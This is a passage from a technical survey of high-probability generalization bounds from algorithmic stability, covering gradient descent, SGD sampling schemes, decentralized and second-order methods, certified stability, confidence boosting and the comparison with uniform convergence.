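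No algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for every distribution. Suppose the examples are signs $z$ with mean either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and the loss is $(1-wz)/2$ for a number $w$ between $-1$ and $1$. A model's excess losses in the two cases sum to $\epsilon$, so one of them is at least $\epsilon/2$. When $\epsilon$ is a small enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, $n$ signs are too few to tell the cases apart with failure probability $\delta$.

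The next table shows the error bounds these results give for a million examples, with the published constants. The column for 2010 uses the $\lambda$ that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prescribe. The other two columns use the $\lambda$ that minimizes the bound.

| Failure probability δ | Markov (2010) | 2019 tail | 2026 tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.072 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.086 |
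| 0.0001 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.099 |
| 0.000001 | no information | 0.55 | 0.12 |

At $\delta = 0.01$, Markov's inequality still gives the smallest limit. The limit from the 2026 tail becomes smaller than Markov's at a failure probability of about one in 400. The 2019 limit is so large here that it becomes smaller than Markov's only at failure probabilities below one in ten thousand.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues actually suspected something a little stronger than a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Their remark was about losses that are $\lambda$-strongly convex without a penalty, for which they had proved an excess loss of at most $4/(\delta\lambda n)$. For fixed $\lambda$ this is of order $1/n$, a rate that no argument that bounds $\Delta$ separately can give, since $\Delta$ includes the sampling error. The 2021 excess-loss bound of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy gives this rate up to a factor of $\log n$.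 A model at distance $d$ from the best one has an excess loss of at least $\lambda d^2/2$, and its loss on any example differs from the best model's by at most $d$. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with $B = 2/\lambda$, and the excess loss is of order $\log(n)\log(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$. The 2026 moment inequality removes the $\log n$ here too.

In practice, an optimizer finds only an approximate minimizer. If its penalized loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then by strong convexity its parameters are within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ of the exact minimizer. With $\epsilon = 8/(\lambda n^2)$ this distance is $4/(\lambda n)$, and $\gamma$ at most triples. Feldman and Vondrák remark that an accuracy of $1/n$ is enough, but at $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$ this argument only bounds the distance by order $n^{-1/4}$. An optimizer that chose erratically among near-minimizers could be that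 unstable.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from a fixed point and repeatedly moves the parameters against the gradient of the training loss. We want to know how quickly two runs from the same starting point separate when their training sets differ in one example.

We also need the loss to be $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\sigma$ times the distance moved. We first consider a single parameter and the $n-1$ examples that the two runs share. Suppose the runs are a distance $d$ apart. The slope at the right-hand run is at least the slope at the left-hand run, by convexity, and exceeds it by at most $\sigma d$, by smoothness. The step therefore moves the right-hand run left relative to the other by between 0 and $\eta\sigma d$. If $\eta \le 2/\sigma$, the runs end up at most $d$ apart, even if they change places.

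The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gradients of a convex, $\sigma$-smooth function at $w$ and $w'$. Such functions satisfy $(g-g')\cdot(w-w') \ge \|g-g'\|^2/\sigma$, and expanding the square gives

$$\|(w - \eta g) - (w' - \eta g')\|^2 \le \|w-w'\|^2 - \eta\Big(\frac{2}{\sigma}-\eta\Big)\|g-g'\|^2.$$

The last term cannot increase the distance between the runs as long as $\eta \le 2/\sigma$. If a step leaves the ball of allowed parameters, the algorithm moves to the nearest point in the ball, which doesn't increase the distance either.

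Only the example that differs can increase the distance between the runs. Its gradient has length at most 1 and weight $1/n$, so it moves each run by at most $\eta/n$ per step, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta/n$. After $T$ steps the distance is at most $2\eta T/n$, and since the loss is 1-Lipschitz, $\gamma = 2\eta T/n$. If the step sizes vary, their sum replaces $\eta T$.

For $\lambda$-strongly convex losses, Hardt and colleagues showed that a step with $\eta \le 1/\sigma$ also shrinks the distance by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda/2$. Older differences then fade, and the sum of all contributions stays below

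$$\frac{2\eta}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{\eta\lambda} = \frac{4}{\lambda n}$$

however long training lasts. This is the same value as for the exact minimizer.

Without strong convexity, the number of steps determines the compromise. The table uses $n = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = \eta = 1$. Its last column multiplies $\gamma$ by $\ln(1/\delta) \approx 4.6$ for $\delta = 0.01$, as in the 2026 bound, but omits the bound's constants and the sampling error, which does not depend on the number of steps.

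| Steps | γ | Shortfall at most | γ + shortfall | 4.6γ + shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 47 | 0.0094 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The best number of steps is 100 for the mean but 47 for a guarantee at $\delta = 0.01$, because instability counts for more in the guarantee. In general, substituting $\eta = 1/\sigma$ and about $\sigma\sqrt{n/\log(1/\delta)}$ steps gives an excess loss of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Feldman and Vondrák's own result uses $\sigma\sqrt n/\log n$ steps and has the rate $\log(n/\delta)/\sqrt n$. These step counts come from the form of the bounds and are not practical recommendations. With the published constant in front of $\gamma$, the lowest value in the last column would be about 0.81, after only five steps.

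The limit on $\Delta$ holds for any number of steps, whether or not the model is close to minimizing the training loss. It therefore covers gradient descent as people run it in practice, as well as the schedules with convergence proofs. The losses need not be smooth either. Feldman and Vondrák note that one can replace each loss with a $\sigma$-smooth one that differs from it by at most $1/(2\sigma)$. With $\sigma = \sqrt n$, each loss changes by at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and the number of steps rises to about $n/\log n$.

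### Two sources of chance in SGD

SGD computes each step from one example or a small batch, so its estimation error depends on both the random training set and the random choice of examples at each step. There are two ways to handle this second source of randomness.

At each step, SGD uses each example with probability $1/n$, so the example that differs adds at most $2\eta/n$ to the distance between two runs, averaged over SGD's random choices. The averaged loss therefore has $\gamma = 2\eta T/n$, as in full gradient descent. Many papers, including *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, define stability using this average. But as we saw with the coin-flip learner, a tail bound for the averaged loss does not limit the error of a single run.

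The alternative is to fix the choices before looking at the data, as in Fan and Lei's analysis, which makes SGD a deterministic algorithm. If $s_i$ is the sum of the step sizes that the run applies to example $i$, then

$$\gamma = 2\max_i s_i.$$

Feldman and Vondrák's theorem for SGD requires only that this maximum is rarely large. Suppose that $\max_i s_i$ stays below $\zeta$ except with probability $\beta$ over the choices. Then, except with probability $\beta+\delta$ over both sources of chance, and up to a constant,

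$$|\Delta| \lesssim \zeta\log n\,\log\frac n\delta + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof applies the tail bound to the training set for every good sequence, then uses a union bound to add the probability of a bad sequence. With the 2026 tail bound, the first term becomes $\zeta\log(1/\delta)$.

How large $\zeta$ has to be depends on the sampling scheme. Under random shuffling, SGD uses every example exactly once per pass, in random order. With a constant step size $\eta$ and batches of one, $r$ passes give $s_i = r\eta$ for all $i$. There are no bad sequences, $\beta$ is 0, and $\gamma$ has the same value as for the averaged loss. With batches of $k$ examples, each example has weight $1/k$ in its batch, so $s_i = r\eta/k$.

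Under sampling with replacement, SGD draws every example independently, so the counts vary. For $n = 10{,}000$ and batches of one, a union bound over the examples gives these limits:

| Steps | Average uses per example | Limit on uses of any example, except with probability of about 0.001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 156 | 1.6 |

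With $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 steps, $\gamma$ is 0.02 for shuffling and at most 0.18 for sampling with replacement. The difference is at most logarithmic in $n$ and shrinks as training continues.

Shuffling is more common in practice than sampling with replacement, and it gives better stability. But excess loss also depends on the shortfall, and Feldman and Vondrák wrote in 2019 that very little was known about the training loss that SGD reaches with shuffling. They therefore bound the excess loss for sampling with replacement. After $n$ steps of size $1/\sqrt n$, it is at most of order $\log(n)\log^2(n/\delta)/\sqrt n$. Substituting the 2026 tail reduces this to $\log(n/\delta)\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$. One of the remaining logarithms comes from repeated draws, and the bound on SGD's training loss also contains logarithms.

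When SGD makes a single pass over new examples, an older argument works without stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that online learning methods, which process examples one by one, already had guarantees that depend only logarithmically on $1/\delta$. Stability becomes necessary when SGD reuses examples, because a later step then depends on them twice.

London studied the same two sources of chance in 2017. As Feldman and Vondrák describe it, that analysis measures how much the estimation error changes when one of the algorithm's $T$ random choices changes. It requires independent draws at each step, which excludes shuffling, and its bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt T$. A rough calculation shows why this factor matters for convex losses. Changing one choice can move the final parameters by up to $2\eta$, and by the bounded-differences inequality, $T$ such choices have a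 combined effect of order $\eta\sqrt T$, which is a constant when $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$. London concentrated on smooth and strongly convex losses, for which the effect of early choices fades.

### Many machines and second-order steps

In *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend the fixed-choices approach to training on several machines without a central server. Each of $m$ workers holds $n$ examples and its own copy of the model. At each step, a worker averages its parameters with its neighbours' in a network, then takes a gradient step on one of its own examples. The final model is the average of all copies.

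Replacing one example affects one worker directly and the others through the network. For convex losses, Wang and colleagues limit the root mean square of the stability values, one per example, to

$$\frac{4\sqrt2\,\eta^2\sigma T}{1-\rho} + \frac{2\sqrt2\,\eta}{m}\,c,$$

where $c$ is the root mean square number of times that a worker uses one of its examples. The number $\rho$ describes the network. It is 0 if every worker averages with all others and close to 1 if information spreads slowly. The tail bound of Fan and Lei for separate stability values then limits $\Delta$ with a logarithm of $1/\delta$.

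Wang and colleagues state that step size $1/\sqrt T$ and $T = mn$ steps give an error of order $1/\sqrt{mn}$, but this does not follow from their formula. With that step size, $\eta^2 T = 1$, so the first term equals $4\sqrt2\,\sigma/(1-\rho)$ for any amount of data. For $\sigma = 1$ it is at least 5.7, although losses do not exceed 1. A smaller step size would fix the estimation-error bound. With $\eta = 1/(mn)$ and $T = (mn)^{3/2}$, both terms are of order $1/\sqrt{mn}$, but a total of 10,000 examples would then require a million steps instead of 10,000. The comparison with earlier work is also flawed. Wang and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to earlier bounds on the mean of $\Delta$, but the inequality requires a nonnegative variable and $\Delta$ can be negative.

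For second-order methods, the results so far are weaker than a tail bound. The Gauss–Newton method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that approximates the curvature of the training loss, so it takes longer steps in flat directions. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) analyses a version with random batches for wide neural networks. Stability is harder to prove for this method because replacing a training example changes the matrix as well as the gradient.

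Cayci defines stability as an average over batches and concludes that the mean of $\Delta$ is small. Even with the 2026 tail bound, this stability value would limit only the error averaged over batches. The analysis also keeps the parameters close to their starting values and assumes that the gradients at different training inputs are sufficiently independent. Cayci cites work in which this assumption holds for networks with width of order $n^2\log n$. For 10,000 examples, that is about a billion units per layer, ignoring constants.

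The method adds a constant, called damping, to the curvature matrix to keep steps from becoming too long. More damping improves the stability bound but slows the fit, much as a larger $\lambda$ does in regularized fitting.

### Training without convexity

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, and the argument that a step never separates two runs fails. The slope can now fall from left to right by as much as $\sigma d$ over a distance $d$. The two runs then move away from each other, and one step can multiply their distance by $1+\eta\sigma$. Adding the contribution of the example that differs, and summing over $T$ steps of gradient descent, gives

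$$\gamma \le \frac{2}{\sigma n}\Big((1+\eta\sigma)^T - 1\Big).$$

For a million examples and $\eta\sigma = 0.1$, the bound is 0.028 after 100 steps, but after 150 steps it is above 3 and gives no information. Wang and colleagues find the same exponential growth for decentralized SGD. If the step size falls as $1/t$, the bound grows more slowly, as $T^\sigma$.

Some of this growth is real. For example, gradient descent may start on a ridge between two valleys, with the data determining which side it descends. If the training set is almost evenly balanced, replacing one example can send the run into the other valley. The two runs differ by only about $1/n$ at first, but the slope of the ridge multiplies the difference at every step. Even if such training sets almost never occur, they alone can bring $\gamma$ close to 1.

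According to Feldman and Vondrák, Hardt and colleagues conjectured that stability can help explain why deep networks do well on new data. The bounds for convex losses do not settle the conjecture. The exponential formula is too weak to support it for realistic training, and because the formula is only an upper bound, its weakness does not refute the conjecture either.

### Certified stability of small networks

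The largest difference we observe when retraining a network on a few modified training sets is only a lower limit on $\gamma$. A guarantee needs an upper limit, which *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026) computes with methods from software verification.

At each training step, the computation stores an interval for each parameter, containing the parameter's value for every training set that differs from the actual one in at most $k$ examples. After training, it passes a test point through the network with these intervals in place of the weights and obtains an interval for the loss. This interval contains the loss for every such training set, so its width bounds how much replacing up to $k$ examples can change the loss at that point. The method does not assume convexity or smoothness.

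This limits sensitivity only near one training set, whereas the mean of $\Delta$ depends on all of them. The paper therefore combines the limits for all $k$ into one number $B$, with less weight on training sets that are further away:

$$B = \max_k\, U_k\, e^{-k/\sqrt n}.$$

Here $U_k$ is a limit on the effect of one further replacement in any training set within $k$ replacements of the actual one. The weights ensure that the ideal version of this number, with the exact effects in place of the computed limits, changes by a factor of at most $e^{1/\sqrt n}$ when one example changes. The bounded-differences inequality, applied to the logarithm of that ideal number, then gives

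$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta \le B\,\exp\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac18\right) \quad \text{except with probability } \delta.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$ the correction factor is about 3.9 for every sample size. Although the factor depends on $\delta$, the formula is still an expectation bound, because it limits the mean of $\Delta$ over all training sets, not its value for a particular trained network. The failure probability $\delta$ is the chance that the actual training set gives a misleading value of $B$.

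The experiments used small networks. One group classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with 500 training examples, 50 input features and usually one hidden layer of 16 units. A network of that size has fewer than 900 parameters. A second group sorted photographs into animals and other objects, using features from a fixed image model, ResNet-18. A third group detected hate speech in tweets from the outputs of three small language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Training changed only the small classifier on top, not the language models, so the experiments did not test the stability of training a language model.

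In these tests, the certified bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than valid bounds from formulas like those of Hardt and colleagues. They were about as small as estimates that have no guarantee because they replace the unknown constants in such formulas with measured values. One such estimate repeatedly fell below the actual difference between training and test loss. Computing the certified bounds for 100 values of $k$, 500 examples and 100 training steps took between 2.0 and 3.5 seconds on average.

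The intervals have to cover every possible combination of parameter values, including many that no training set could produce. This excess accumulates, so the bounds become looser with more layers and more training steps. Clipping the gradients to a smaller maximum size makes the bounds tighter. Uniform stability is demanding because it depends on the worst test point, and in an experiment with two-dimensional data, the point where the loss could change most was far from any data. The main version of the method avoids this problem by averaging over validation examples instead.

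But a validation set gives a simpler guarantee. The digit experiments used 1,000 validation examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate of the trained network itself is within 0.043 of the rate measured on those examples, with probability at least 0.95. A certified stability bound can still be useful for comparing training methods, since it shows how much a single example can affect each of them.

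For the error of a single run, the paper offers a second, much looser bound. It requires a stability value that covers all possible training sets and then uses the argument from 2002, which multiplies this value by

$$1+\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta)},$$

or about 56 for $n = 500$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The paper suggests that a sharper tail bound could improve the result. With the constants published so far, it would do the opposite for networks of this kind: the 2026 bound multiplies the stability value by about 270, and it becomes the better of the two only above roughly 12,000 training examples.

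## Reaching high confidence by training several times

All the tail bounds so far limit the error of one run on the full training set. Someone who only wants a good model can instead train several models on separate parts of the data, then keep the one that does best on examples none of them has seen. A bound on the mean excess loss is then enough for high confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace this method, called confidence boosting, to work by Schapire from 1989, thirty years before the first nearly sharp tail bound.

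### From the mean to high confidence

Let $r(k)$ be an upper bound on an algorithm's mean excess loss when it trains on $k$ examples. Excess loss is measured relative to the best model in the class, so it is never negative if the algorithm returns a model from that class. Markov's inequality therefore applies, and the excess loss of a single run exceeds $e\,r(k)$ with probability at most $1/e$. The same argument fails for the signed error $\Delta$, which can be negative.

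We set aside $m$ of the $n$ examples, split the rest into $K$ equal parts and train one model on each part. The models are independent, so the probability that all their errors exceed $e\,r(k)$ is at most $e^{-K}$. If $K$ is $\ln(2/\delta)$, rounded up, this probability is at most $\delta/2$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the logarithm is about 14.5, so 15 models are enough.

We still have to find a good one among them. If we keep the model with the lowest loss on the $m$ held-out examples, its true loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the error of the validation set. Altogether, except with probability $\delta$,

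$$\text{excess loss} \le e\; r\!\left(\frac{n-m}{K}\right) + 2L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4K/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the sample into $K+1$ equal parts and use one of them to select a model. The selection term in their printed theorem divides by the full sample size $n$, but the held-out part contains only $n/(K+1)$ examples, so the term should be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{K+1}$, which is 4 for 15 models. With this correction, the bound still depends on $1/\delta$ only through logarithms.

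The table applies the formula to regularized fitting with a million examples, a fifth of them held out. With the best penalty, the stability bound on the mean gives $r(k) = 2.8/\sqrt k$. The last column repeats the limits from the 2026 tail bound for a single run on all the data.

| Failure probability δ | Models | Examples per model | Limit with boosting | Limit for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
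| 0.01 | 6 | 133,333 | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 100,000 | 0.034 | 0.086 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 80,000 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| 0.000001 | 15 | 53,333 | 0.047 | 0.12 |

In every row, the limit from boosting is less than half the limit from the tail bound. Both are of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, the best possible order for this problem, and the difference comes from the large constant in the tail bound. For excess loss of this kind, limits of the best order could therefore be obtained before sharp tail bounds were known.

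A smaller limit does not imply a better model, because each of the 15 models is trained on only 53,333 examples. The bound on mean excess loss is 0.012 for each of them, compared with 0.0028 for a single run on all million examples. Retraining on all the data after the selection would probably give a better model, but the guarantee would not apply to it. Computing time is less of a problem, since the 15 small runs together take no longer than one large run if time is proportional to the number of examples.

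The failure probability of $1/e$ per run is only a convenient choice. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) notes that, for ordinary classification errors, validation can boost confidence from any constant failure probability below 1. For example, if each run fails 90% of the time, 138 runs are enough for $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

### Converting in the other direction

Turning a high-probability bound on excess loss into a bound on the mean requires some control over the rare failures. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a failure costs at most 1. For unbounded losses, Mey uses the witness condition, which involves two constants $u$ and $c$. Take any model and consider the difference between its loss and the best model's loss at each point. The points where this difference is at most $u$ must account for at least a fraction $c$ of the model's excess loss. If the excess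 loss is at most $\varepsilon$ except with probability $\delta$, and $\varepsilon \le u$, then its mean is at most

$$\frac{1}{c}\big(\varepsilon + (u-\varepsilon)\,\delta\big).$$

Mey applies this to a bound of $\varepsilon = 1/(\delta n)$. For $u = c = 1$, the best choice of $\delta$ gives a mean of at most $2/\sqrt n - 1/n$, so the rate drops from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt n$. Mey leaves open whether this loss is real or comes from the proof. It comes from the proof, which uses the bound at only one value of $\delta$. If the bound holds for the same model at every $\delta$, we can integrate the tail:

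$$\int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{1}{nt}\right)dt = \frac{1+\ln n}{n}.$$

At $n = 10{,}000$ this is 0.001 instead of 0.02. Boosting does not allow such an integration, because the number of models depends on $\delta$, so each $\delta$ gives a different procedure. But with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and losses between 0 and 1, the simple conversion adds at most $10^{-6}$ to the mean.

### When selection costs more than training

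The selection term is of order $1/\sqrt m$ no matter how fast the algorithm learns. Suppose the depot has 10,000 days of battery records, trains six models on half of them and uses the other half for selection. With $\delta = 0.01$, the training term is about 0.0003, but the selection term is 0.056, about 200 times larger.

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2019), in *From low probability to high confidence in stochastic convex optimization*, raise this objection for strongly convex problems, where training to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples but measuring a loss to the same accuracy takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. They instead select a model by its position among the others. For each model, they find the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of all the models, and they keep the model with the smallest ball. If each run lands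 within some distance of the best parameters with probability at least 2/3, the selected model lies within three times that distance with probability at least $1-e^{-K/18}$.

For the depot with $\delta = 0.01$, this takes 83 models, each trained on 120 days, and bounds the excess loss by 0.019. The bound falls like $1/n$ as the number of records grows. In general, it contains a factor of $9\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the true loss. For the depot $\kappa$ is 1, but in badly scaled problems it can be in the thousands. Davis and colleagues reduce the dependence on $\kappa$ to powers of $\log \kappa$. Their method, proxBoost, repeats the selection on a sequence of problems, each with an added penalty that pulls the solution towards the previous solution. The penalty doubles each time, which makes the curvature more even.

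The objection is weaker if losses are bounded and satisfy the Bernstein condition, as the depot's do. Chance then has little effect on the comparison between two good models, and the selection error is of order $1/m$, up to logarithms. According to Yuan and Li, Mehta showed in 2017 that for exp-concave losses, boosting can turn a fast rate for the mean into a high-probability bound with almost the same rate.

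Splitting the data can also make the error rate worse than optimal. Aden-Ali and colleagues compare the boosted one-inclusion graph algorithm with the optimum for classification problems where some classifier in the class fits all the labels. Boosting gives an error rate of order $d\log(1/\delta)/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and the optimal rate is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$. For $d = 100$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the first expression is about twelve times the second. Aden-Ali and colleagues also point out that the method can fail for noisy data if the algorithm returns models from outside the class.

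Splitting the data into separate parts does help with privacy, though. In *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (2026), each person's data enter only one run, so the vector of all results has the same privacy guarantee as a single run. The selection uses only these results. The proof takes many runs, $128\ln(1/\delta)$ of them, or 1,769 for $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

If losses are heavy-tailed, a few extreme held-out examples can cause the wrong model to be selected. *Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially* (Qian, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a vote instead. In one example, the task is to choose a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes the mean of $wz$, where $z$ has mean 1. The right answer is 0, but an empirical risk minimizer returns 1 whenever the sample mean of $z$ is negative, which a single extreme value can cause. Qian and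 colleagues train on many small random subsets and return the most frequent answer, so an extreme value affects only the subsets that contain it. If 21 runs on separate parts of the data each fail with probability 0.1, for example, a majority of them fail only about once in 740,000 times. Continuous models rarely coincide, so every candidate whose loss on a subset is close to the lowest gets a vote from that subset.

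### The original run keeps its tail

Boosting gives no guarantee for the algorithm it uses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this matters in what they call the general learning setting, where the loss can be any bounded function of a model and an example. In supervised classification, if a problem is learnable, an empirical risk minimizer learns it with a bound that grows only like $\log(1/\delta)$. In the general setting, an empirical risk minimizer may have no such bound even when the problem is learnable. Their counterexample is the problem with two good models and many bad ones, where at $n = 10{,}000$ about one run in 125 has an excess loss of 1 and the rest have 0. Every empirical risk minimizer for this problem fails with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, so no better analysis could give it an exponential tail.

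Boosting works very well on the same problem. Suppose we train five models on 1,000 examples each and hold out the other 5,000. Each run fails with probability 0.025, which is higher than before, but the probability that all five fail is only about one in a hundred million. Selecting a good model is easy because a bad model has a loss of 1 on practically every held-out example, while a good model's average loss is about 0.

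Even so, a small excess loss does not make the training loss reliable. If we boost the coin-flip algorithm on labels that are fair coin flips, the selected model's excess loss is 0, but its training loss still differs from its true loss by 1/2. The held-out loss estimates the true loss correctly, but that doesn't help someone who uses the training loss to decide when to stop training or to compare settings.

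### Selecting a run with a reliable training loss

To boost confidence in the training loss itself, we need a quantity that is never negative and has a small mean. Yuan and Li (2022), in *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L2-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms*, use $|\Delta|$. Their condition, $L_2$-stability, limits the root mean square change in loss when one example changes:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \gamma_2(n).$$

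The average covers the data, the test point and the algorithm's random choices, which are the same in both runs. Squaring prevents the cancellation that on-average stability allows. Since most error terms are nearly uncorrelated, Yuan and Li obtain

$$\mathbb{E}|\Delta| \le 3\gamma_2(n) + \frac{2L}{\sqrt n}.$$

For this to hold, the condition must also cover test points that belong to one of the two training sets. If it covered only fresh points, the coin-flip algorithm would have $\gamma_2 = 0$, although its $|\Delta|$ is always 1/2. Yuan and Li's definition does not state this requirement, but their proof uses the condition at training examples. This does not affect their results for SGD, which bound the distance between parameters and therefore the change in loss at every point.

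The procedure is a form of subbagging, which means training on random subsets drawn without replacement. It divides the data into $K$ equal parts and trains on each, then computes every model's validation loss on the other $K-1$ parts. It keeps the model with the smallest absolute difference between training and validation loss. With $K$ of order $\log(1/\delta)$, their Theorem 1 states that, except with probability $\delta$ and up to a constant,

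$$|R - \hat R| \lesssim \frac{1}{K}\left(\gamma_2\!\left(\frac nK\right) + L\sqrt{\frac Kn}\right) + L\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the selected model's true loss and $\hat R$ is its average loss on all $n$ examples. The factor $1/K$ makes the bound look stronger than it is. The model trained on only one of the $K$ parts, so nearly all of $\hat R$ is validation loss. Even if the algorithm had no stability and we picked one of the $K$ models at random, that model would satisfy $|R - \hat R| \le L/K$ plus an ordinary validation error.

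Comparing the selected model's true loss with its loss on its own part of the data is more informative. If every validation loss is within $v$ of the true loss, the selected model's $|\Delta|$ is at most $2v$ above the smallest $|\Delta|$ among the $K$ runs. By Markov's inequality, that smallest value is very probably of order $\gamma_2(n/K) + L\sqrt{K/n}$. So the selected model's training loss is reliable, but the training losses of the other $K-1$ models may not be.

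The selected model may also be a poor one, because a run that returns a constant prediction can have a tiny $|\Delta|$ and a large excess loss. To bound excess loss, Yuan and Li therefore select the model with the lowest validation loss, as in ordinary boosting, which may be a different model.

Yuan and Li's bound has no factor of $\log n$, but, as they acknowledged, it applies only to one of $K$ runs on smaller data sets. Four years later, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor for full-data runs of uniformly stable algorithms. The remaining advantage of Yuan and Li's approach is that it requires a weaker condition, $L_2$-stability. For SGD that draws examples with replacement, $L_2$-stability depends on the root mean square number of times an example is used, rather than the maximum number.

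### New seeds on the same data

If only the algorithm's random choices cause large errors, training each model on a small part of the data wastes many examples. In a follow-up, *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, Yuan and Li train all $K$ models on the same examples with different random seeds, then select one using a held-out fraction $\mu$ of the data. About $2\ln(2/\delta)$ seeds are enough, or 30 for $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

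New seeds cannot correct for an unlucky training set, because all the models share it. The follow-up therefore averages the squared change in loss only over the seeds and requires the limit to hold for every training set and test point. Under this condition, the average of $|\Delta|$ over seeds is small for nearly all training sets, so Markov's inequality can be applied to the seeds. The bound again contains a factor of $\log n$, because the proof adapts the nested halvings from 2020. The bound's sampling error is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 2 if half the data are held out and about 10 if only 1% are.

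## The comparison with uniform convergence

Most of the proofs so far, and all of the retraining schemes, turn a bound on a mean into one that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. This step takes a few lines for uniform convergence, the older way to bound estimation error. Uniform convergence means that training loss and true loss are close for every model in a class at the same time, so they are also close for whichever model an algorithm picks from it.

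Feldman and Vondrák (2019) draw the usual contrast between uniform convergence, which gives exponentially decaying tails for the estimation error, and most notions of stability, which "only lead to bounds on the expectation or the second moment". *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) contrasts controlling a whole class with controlling one selected output, and notes that average stability "does not immediately provide a high-probability statement".

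### Why the tail costs so little

Fix a class of models before seeing any data. For a model $h$ in the class, write $R_h$ for its true loss and $\hat R_h$ for its training loss, and let

$$G = \max_h |R_h - \hat R_h|$$

be the largest gap in the class. Replacing one training example leaves every true loss as it was and changes every training loss by at most $L/n$. Each gap therefore changes by at most $L/n$, and so does the largest one. The bounded-differences inequality gives, except with probability $\delta$,

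$$G \le \mathbb{E}\,G + L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This argument does not involve an algorithm. For the error $\Delta$ of a trained model, the corresponding sensitivity is $2\gamma + L/n$, because a new example can make the algorithm output another model with a very different gap. Such a change of model does not affect $G$, which is the maximum gap over all models.

The size of the class affects only the mean of $G$. For a class of $M$ models, the earlier bound on the average of the largest of several errors applies to the $2M$ signed gaps, each with $\sigma = L/(2\sqrt n)$:

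$$\mathbb{E}\,G \le L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M)}{2n}}.$$

The table uses $n = 10{,}000$ and $L = 1$.

| Models in the class | Mean of G at most | Limit at δ = 0.01 | Limit at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| $10^{100}$ | 0.107 | 0.123 | 0.134 |

In every row, going from a failure probability of one in a hundred to one in a million adds 0.011. (Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound, as for a validation set, gives slightly smaller limits, such as 0.025 for 1,000 models at $\delta = 0.01$.)

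For infinite classes, a version of the swapping argument bounds the mean. Draw a second training set $z_1', \dots, z_n'$ and use its average loss in place of the true loss. Then flip a fair coin for each $i$ to decide whether $z_i$ and $z_i'$ change places. This does not affect the joint distribution, and with random signs $\sigma_i$ for the coins we get

$$\mathbb{E}\max_h (R_h - \hat R_h) \le \mathbb{E}\max_h \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\big(\ell(h,z_i') - \ell(h,z_i)\big) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\max_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i).$$

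The last average, called the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the losses in the class can correlate with random noise. If a class of classifiers can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the training inputs, some classifier in the class is wrong exactly where $\sigma_i = +1$. The average is then 1/2 and the bound is 1, which gives no information.

### Tuning and stopping inside the class

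The bound on $G$ holds for all models in the class simultaneously, so it applies however the final model is chosen, as long as that model belongs to the class. Someone can train a thousand times and keep the run with the lowest training loss, stop when the loss falls below a threshold, or start again because they dislike the result, all without changing the bound. A stability bound requires a union bound over runs or checkpoints in each of these cases.

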